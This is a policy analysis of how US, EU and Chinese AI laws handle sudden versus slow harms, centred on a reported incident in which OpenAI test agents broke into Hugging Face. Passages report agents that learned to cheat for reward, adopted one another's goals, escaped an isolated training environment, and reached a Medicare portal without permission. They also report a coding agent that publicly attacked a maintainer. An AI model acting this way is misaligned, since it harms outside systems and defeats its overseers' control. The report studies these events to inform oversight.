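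The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has also been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The public learned of the inquiry in late September, but it had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the disclosure cannot have started it. The disclosure may, however, have changed what investigators asked.

California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). No court has tested his claims. He wants an order requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each of two OpenAI entities. The penalties would total about $400,000 if a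 court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order would probably matter more than either sum.

### A voluntary accord and an unfinished set of bills

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it. The White House was considering whether to make it binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

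In December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). One aim is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This resembles what happened in July, so the incident probably influenced the accord. The companies and the president also had an election five weeks away in which AI was a prominent issue.

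Congress has been slower. By late November, none of the federal proposals for mandatory safety rules had become law, according to Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the requirements for AI developers. The proposals include:

- The FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
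- The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

These descriptions come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act dates from June, so its sponsors had proposed a solution before the break-in gave them an example. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December one sponsor was rewriting the bill and the other had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that this Congress does not pass will lapse when the next one begins in January 2027, and its supporters will have to start again. Hawley will also lose his chairmanship, because Democrats will control the Senate.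 They have said they intend to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, so they may pursue his questions after his inquiry ends.

It is too early to conclude that the incident will produce no federal law. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act about seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. When Trump signed a different bill on December 3, it had been less than five months since the Hugging Face disclosure. That law speeds up permits for energy projects and for the data centers that run AI, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. It also requires new data centers to plan to pay for any increase in electricity demand.

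Higher electricity bills are a diffuse harm because they cost millions of households a little every month. Voters had complained loudly about data centers and passed more than 40 local measures to restrict them. This slow, widely shared cost got federal legislation before the sudden incident did. But the protection was part of a larger bargain that helps the industry build faster, and unlike most diffuse harms from AI, the cost appears on a monthly bill.

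State laws on AI safety have gone further than federal ones, but the main state laws were passed before the break-in, so they were not a response to it. California's reporting requirements took effect in January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

### Sudden incidents that few people saw

A sudden event brings a response only if someone outside the AI company finds out about it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government learned of this only in September. Until then, this sudden event was as invisible to the government as a slow harm would have been.

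California's complaint suggests that this was common. It alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. If so, the public knew of about a third. Many of the others may have been trivial, and not all 80 were necessarily successful attacks. Still, the Hugging Face case alone can't show how well sudden AI incidents get corrected, because other companies' systems may keep no record that an agent was there, and a developer may prefer not to tell them.

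Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face had begun to contain the damage before OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19. A smaller organization with a weaker security team might not have noticed the intrusion. In that case the harm would have been just as sudden, but only OpenAI could have reported it.

### The dispute over warning shots

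OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning an AI incident that alarms people while there is still time to act. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe hope for one, because they expect a small disaster to persuade governments to prevent a large one. Others who share this fear think this hope is dangerous.

Campaigners for a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, have listed what would make a warning shot effective. It has to be likely to happen, and early enough to leave time for a response. It has to be visceral, and sudden enough that people do not get used to it in stages. It has to surprise them, because an event they expected will not change their minds. They have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development as a result, and someone has to have a policy ready.

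Some campaigners conclude that an effective warning shot may never come. An engineered pandemic would be horrifying, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped to create the virus, and governments might respond by spending more on AI for medicine. Armed robots have spread through warfare in small steps, which gives people time to get used to them.

The Hugging Face incident meets some of the criteria. It was sudden, and OpenAI's own records identified the culprit. But most people had no reason to feel it, since nobody died and no service they used stopped working. It also led some people to want more AI rather than less. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident showed the need for "broad access to AI for every defender", and OpenAI gave his company access to its models for cybersecurity.

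A deeper objection is that people have to understand an event before they can take it as a warning. Suppose an AI system that manages equipment in many intensive care units causes several thousand deaths in a few days. The deaths would be concentrated in time but spread over many hospitals, so at first nobody would recognize them as one event. One hospital might blame a power failure, another a faulty software update, and some victims' families might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. On this view, campaigners should teach the public about the risks now instead of relying on a disaster to make people understand them.

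The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also doubt that warning shots will be clear. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent system would not launch a clumsy attack that people could stop, so any disaster that people survive will probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist had misused that system, companies could blame the terrorist or claim that a smarter model would have refused to help.

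Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Some biologists had long warned about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in the laboratory. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments. By August 2025, governments had not agreed to end them. The example is telling, but the pandemic's disputed cause makes it a hard case. Regulators have acted decisively after disasters with a clear cause, such as the September 11 attacks.

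*The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes an effect named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and that other people rightly dismiss it but then keep dismissing it after the technology has improved. This kind of normalization would explain why earlier reports of AI models deceiving their testers had little effect. But the July incident drew responses from senators, investigators and a state attorney general, even though such reports had been common for years. Evidently, people can still react when a model does in the real world what earlier models did in contrived tests.

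One person may see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, while another sees it as proof that the safeguards held or that the danger was exaggerated. NASA's managers took the second view of the space shuttle's damaged seals for years.

Defenders of the idea reasonably answer that today's AI models are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and that companies replace them often. A system might therefore attempt something harmful before it can succeed, which would make partial failures more likely than older theories of AI risk assumed. Governments are also bad at regulating hypothetical dangers, and an incident gives them a real event to respond to. The defenders accept that an ambiguous incident could lead to a poor response, so they want to prepare for such incidents.

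Preparation could mean drafting laws in advance, agreeing on what evidence would justify a pause, or training people to investigate quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares support preparation too, but they think governments should act on the evidence they already have. They point out that after September 11 the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A prepared group can use a crisis for its own purposes, even if its plan doesn't address the cause.

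In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, its members plan to ask their contacts in industry and government what went wrong and advise Congress on how to respond. They will depend on companies' willingness to talk, because a caucus has no power to demand documents. Another risk is that people waiting for a warning shot may exaggerate weak evidence, and the public may then stop listening to them.

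### Whether the response reached the cause

The response to the Hugging Face incident was very strong relative to the harm. Nobody was injured, and the incidents AI companies had disclosed by November had caused no widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Yet OpenAI interrupted the training of its most important products and asked Congress for mandatory national rules, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. By contrast, after OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, it kept a model that still flattered people as its default for months. The sudden incident got far more attention than the slow harm relative to the injuries involved, though the difference is easier to defend when judged by what such agents might do next.

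OpenAI says the incident happened partly because its agents had learned to cheat when cheating earned a reward and seldom gave up on a task, even one that seemed impossible. Of the test's 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board. The agents also adopted one another's goals, and the company had left its monitoring programs off during the test. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have caught the behavior more than a day before the break-in.

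The quickest remedies limit what a misbehaving agent can do. OpenAI isolated its test computers more strictly, and it now requires monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Other remedies aim to change the behavior itself, for example by rewarding an agent during training for stopping when a task is broken and for distrusting instructions from strangers.

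On September 20, another agent allegedly escaped its isolated environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, whereas in the spring and summer it had taken weeks to understand what its agents were doing. But the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until people stepped in. If the complaint is accurate, detection had improved a great deal, the procedure for stopping a run had improved less, and agents were still trying to get out.

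One escape is weak evidence about the new training, which OpenAI had only begun to build into its next models. The company may also not know enough about the cause to remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA, whose engineers traced the 1967 Apollo 1 fire to probable faults in particular parts and redesigned the spacecraft. OpenAI has a detailed account of what its agents did. It believes they began to cooperate because habits from training on group tasks carried over to tasks where each agent was meant to work alone, but engineers cannot yet check that explanation as they could check a wire.

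Outside OpenAI, the response has done little to address the reasons a company might keep testing after a warning. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, and Coxon made a similar charge against Anthropic as well. If they are right, the cause is partly commercial, and an accord that the government cannot enforce lets each company decide how much delay to accept.

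## How AI laws and reporting schemes count harm

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents to officials. The harms that companies must report depend on how each law defines an incident, and some of the definitions fit slow harms badly.

### More than 50 people in a single incident

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models and requires the largest of them to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, this means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with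 a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a flaw in an AI agent lets criminals direct it to attack the computers of small clinics, where it then runs unsupervised. Each attack delays treatment for a day or two, and 40 patients a month die across the country as a result, one or two at a time. After five years, 2,400 people have died, but no attack meets the definition because none kills more than 50 people. A single attack that shut down a large hospital network and killed 51 patients would meet it. No exponent in the earlier model gives concentrated deaths a premium this large, since the definition counts those 51 deaths in full and none of the 2,400.

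SB 53 does not define "single incident", so a prosecutor could argue that the flaw is one incident however long it lasts. On that reading, the incident would pass 50 deaths in its second month. After September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers had a similar dispute over whether the two plane crashes were one event or two, and juries gave different answers for different insurers.

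Regardless of timing, a chatbot that gives bad advice about doses would fall outside the definition because bad advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct it covers. Even the imaginary faulty update that sent 900 people to hospital in one day would not count. Timing is therefore only part of the reason the definition excludes ordinary chatbot injuries.

Companies also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Some of these incidents must be reported even with far fewer victims. One injury is enough if it results from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or from loss of control of the model. A model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk counts even if nobody is hurt. A slow harm could qualify as loss of control, but the law does not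 define that term either, and a chatbot that gives slightly bad advice in normal use hardly fits it. The agent attacking the clinics hardly fits it either, because it is doing what its users want.

The legislature narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents. One change, listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. This leaves out some sudden events too. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not count as loss of control, and OpenAI would have had to report it only if it qualified as deception.

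Supporters of SB 53 can fairly reply that the law is meant for catastrophes and that consumer law and the courts deal with other harms. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier, so a law that also covered slow harms might never have passed.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature first passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to ASIS International. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing it with a near copy of the California law, and legislators negotiated some stronger terms, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold of more than 50 people as California's law, the same three kinds of conduct and the same "single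 incident" requirement.

Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has good reason to believe that one occurred. This deadline is one of the law's stronger terms, but it has no effect on a harm that never becomes an incident. The law's yearly review might matter more in the long run. From 2028, the New York office that receives the reports must publish this review, in which it can recommend any change to the law. California's yearly review of its definitions covers only which models and companies the law applies to. New York's officials will therefore have a regular opportunity to propose counting slow harms, if they want to.

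The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold, which a single death is enough to meet. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 sets out when companies must report these incidents.

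| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | "High-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| Deaths needed | More than 50 in a single incident, or one after weight theft or loss of control | The same | One |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 10 after a death |

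When every death is reportable, officials can add up the deaths themselves. A high-risk system that killed 40 people a month could generate 40 reports a month, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early detection of "potentially harmful patterns" as an aim of the reporting scheme. With a threshold of 50 deaths, officials who could notice a connection between the separate deaths never receive reports of them.

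The EU's scheme also has gaps. A general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, though the companies behind the most capable models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face break-in, and argues that future incidents may not be reportable. The EU has also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for products such as machinery (Mondaq, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026), so Article 73 will apply to little until then.

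Causation is a harder problem. Under the Commission's draft, an AI system causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. In the chatbot model, 1,000 of the chatbot's users would have gone to hospital in a given month anyway, and its bad advice sends another 100. The chance that the chatbot was responsible for any one of those 1,100 cases is about 9%, so a company that considered them one by one could conclude each time that the chatbot probably was not the cause. Case-by-case reasoning would also have cleared Vioxx. An odds ratio of 1.59 means that the drug accounted for roughly 37% of the heart disease among the people taking it, so for each patient another cause was more likely.

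A chatbot company might do better than this, because a transcript can show that the chatbot recommended the wrong dose. The law itself, the European Commission's *Article 73*, also requires a report when a link is reasonably likely, which may be a lower bar than the draft's. But nobody can check a transcript in the same way for a gradual change in someone's judgment.

One EU rule gives companies less time to report some serious incidents when unlawful practices happen in several countries at once. A company has only two days to report a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement". One branch of that definition covers unlawful practices "occurring concurrently" in at least three member states, and the Commission reads "concurrently" as simultaneously. The same practice occurring in three countries one after another would not meet that branch.

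In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticize the draft for assuming that a single system fails on a single occasion. Their examples include pricing programs in the German fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, without any company arranging it. Drivers paid a little more each time they filled up, and no one program was at fault. They also cite the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs briefly wiped out nearly a trillion dollars in market value. That crash took minutes, so it shows how hard it is to blame one system but has little to do with gradual harm.

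Their criticism goes slightly too far. The Commission's own examples of reportable breaches include some that are not single occurrences, such as a recruitment system that excludes people because of their ethnicity or gender and a face recognition system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. The draft limits such reports to breaches that interfere with rights "on a large scale", so a harm of this kind is more likely to count if it is spread over many people.

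### A test with ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried out a set of reporting rules on real cases. They took ideas from AI laws and from older schemes for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and bank failures, and combined them into eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response:

1. Did AI help to cause it?
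2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military uses, apply?
3. Is it so dangerous that officials should act before any harm occurs, as when a model helps someone build a biological weapon?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that officials should assess them together?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
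7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a wider weakness?

An incident ends up as "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard".

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Claude; sexualized images made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian-funded influence campaigns; a network of websites that feeds Russian propaganda into chatbots' training data |
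| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; Israeli military targeting software; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on events with a clear start and a traceable cause, such as the espionage. Gomez and colleagues attribute the difficulties with the other events to several features of current laws, two of which concern slow or scattered harms.

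One problem is that officials judge incidents one at a time. Thousands of people, acting without coordination, used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized images of real people who had not consented, including children. At the peak they made about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, while all the images together would score 4 or 5. An official who assessed each image separately could review a million of them without ever raising an alarm. The fourth criterion solved this by treating the images as one case.

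The Grok images were spread across many victims, but they appeared quickly and in public. The case is therefore good evidence that judging incidents one at a time can miss a large total harm, but weaker evidence about harms that develop over years.

Psychological harm from chatbots is a better example of gradual harm, and it too was escalated only because Gomez and colleagues grouped the cases. The severity scale has no suitable entries for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Going by the scale's written descriptions, both the Grok images and the psychological harm scored 3 in several categories but 4 in none, and escalation for severity requires a 4. The escalations therefore seem to rest partly on the researchers' judgment that the harm was obviously serious.

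They acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. They applied their own criteria, which include a rule for grouping, to the cases, and based their claims about SB 53 and the AI Act on reading the texts. Both texts support their main point, since neither has a rule for adding up incidents.

### An alarm that rings always or never

The laws are also built around events, while some harms are what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions. These are continuing, low-severity harms across a large population, with no clear start or end. Grouping the cases makes a standing condition large enough to meet the criteria, but then it meets them every day. People use the big chatbots all over the world, so the harm always crosses borders. If officials escalate whenever the criteria are met, they get constant alerts and learn nothing from them. If they choose not to, a harm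 that may affect hundreds of thousands of people never appears in the system.

Banks deal with standing conditions routinely, and Gomez and colleagues borrow two of their methods.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on computer failures in finance, requires firms to count repeated failures with the same root cause as one incident if they happen at least twice in six months and would be serious when added together. The thresholds for seriousness include more than 10% of a service's users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in two or more member states, and losses above €100,000.

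If California grouped deaths over six months in this way and kept its threshold of more than 50, the flaw that kills 40 people a month would cross it in the second month. A flaw that killed eight people a month would still stay below the threshold, with 48 deaths in any six months, despite killing nearly 100 people a year. Grouping also works only if someone can recognize the separate cases and see that they share a cause. The Post Office could have grouped the complaints about Horizon because it received all of them, but the hospital patients in the chatbot model would be much harder to group.

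The other method is to monitor the rate of harm and set conditions for when to act. Banks lose some money to fraud every day and don't treat each loss as an emergency. They record their usual losses, set a tolerance, and act when losses exceed it. Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI companies should report when the share of users in distress jumps above its usual level, rises steadily over a set period, or passes a fixed limit.

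The fixed limit matters most for slow harm. If a company has to report a harm only when it rises more than 10% from one quarter to the next, a harm that grows by 5% a quarter would become more than two and a half times as common over five years without being reported. A harm that has been constant since the product's launch would never be reported either. Comparing each quarter with a baseline from before the launch would catch both.

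A fixed limit also requires someone to decide how much harm is acceptable, and the comparison with banks is weakest on this point. A bank that tolerates too much fraud loses its own money, but the distress of a chatbot's users costs the company very little, so a company that set its own limit would have an incentive to set it high. Everyone might also come to treat the limit as permission and regard a rate just under it as normal.

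### Who has the data

An alarm based on the rate of harm requires companies to count harm consistently, using the same categories. Banks could monitor losses this way only after they agreed on standard types of loss, and AI companies have no such agreement. OpenAI counts users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic counts conversations with "disempowerment potential", which only partly overlaps with OpenAI's categories. Even specialists can confuse the figures. Gomez and colleagues apply OpenAI's 0.07% figure to psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts together, although it covers only the first two.

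Both companies have also published these numbers in occasional studies, but a regulator would need them every month. The companies hold the conversations, yet they have the least reason to report what they find. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry and see it as an argument for compulsory reporting.

Company data would not reveal everything. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues think no amount of data from AI companies would have done so. Reports from outsiders could fill some of the gap, for example through statistical tests on complaints. California and New York give the public a way to report incidents, but Fernández Ashman and colleagues point out that the EU's draft guidance does not.

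Gomez and colleagues write that no AI framework yet uses alarms based on a change in the rate of harm. Spain comes close. Its AI regulator advises companies with high-risk systems to track safety indicators continuously and set alerts for changes, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*. The advice is not binding, and it concerns how well a system works more than how its users are doing.

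### Laws that do cover slow harms

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. A company that knows a user is a child must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, companies must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made, even if there was no incident and no proof that the chatbot caused harm. The count is an imperfect measure, since it will rise if a chatbot gets better at spotting distress or gains users, but it gives the state regular data on an ongoing problem. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

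China has gone further with its rules on AI services that imitate human personalities, which took effect on July 15, 2026. The December 2025 draft directly addressed emotional dependence, which is a slow harm almost by definition. It would have required companies to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide.

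The EU's Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year whether they contribute to "systemic risks". These include damage to public health, children, elections and people's mental well-being. The platforms must reduce the risks they find, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data, even if no incident has occurred. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide revenue. In January 2026 it used the act to open an investigation into whether the social network X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of the chatbot Grok. But the act covers platforms and search engines, so a chatbot that is neither may fall outside it.

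So governments can regulate slow AI harms, and the narrow definition in SB 53 is a poor guide to what else a state will do. But individual deaths may have contributed a great deal to SB 243. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 three months later, and Garcia campaigned for it. In August 2025, weeks before the final vote, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Both lawsuits included transcripts, which let the public read details of a harm that usually happens in private.

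Psychologists have long thought that a named victim moves people more than a statistic does. In a 2007 experiment, people gave about twice as much money to help one named girl as they did after reading figures about millions of hungry people, but a 2023 replication found no such difference. Even if the effect is weak in donors, relatives can testify and sue when a victim is identified, but not when the harm is known only from statistics.

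The other two laws fit this explanation less well. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act after years of argument about disinformation, hate speech and illegal goods, and that argument didn't center on one death. China's rules resemble its 2021 limit of three hours a week on children's online gaming, which was a response to a habit that officials disliked. The Chinese government also has less need of a public outcry before it can act.

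Changes to SB 243 in the legislature suggest that the deaths influenced its content as well as its timing. Legislators removed provisions that would have barred companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people talking and required them to report how often their chatbots brought up suicide first. They kept the procedure for suicidal users.
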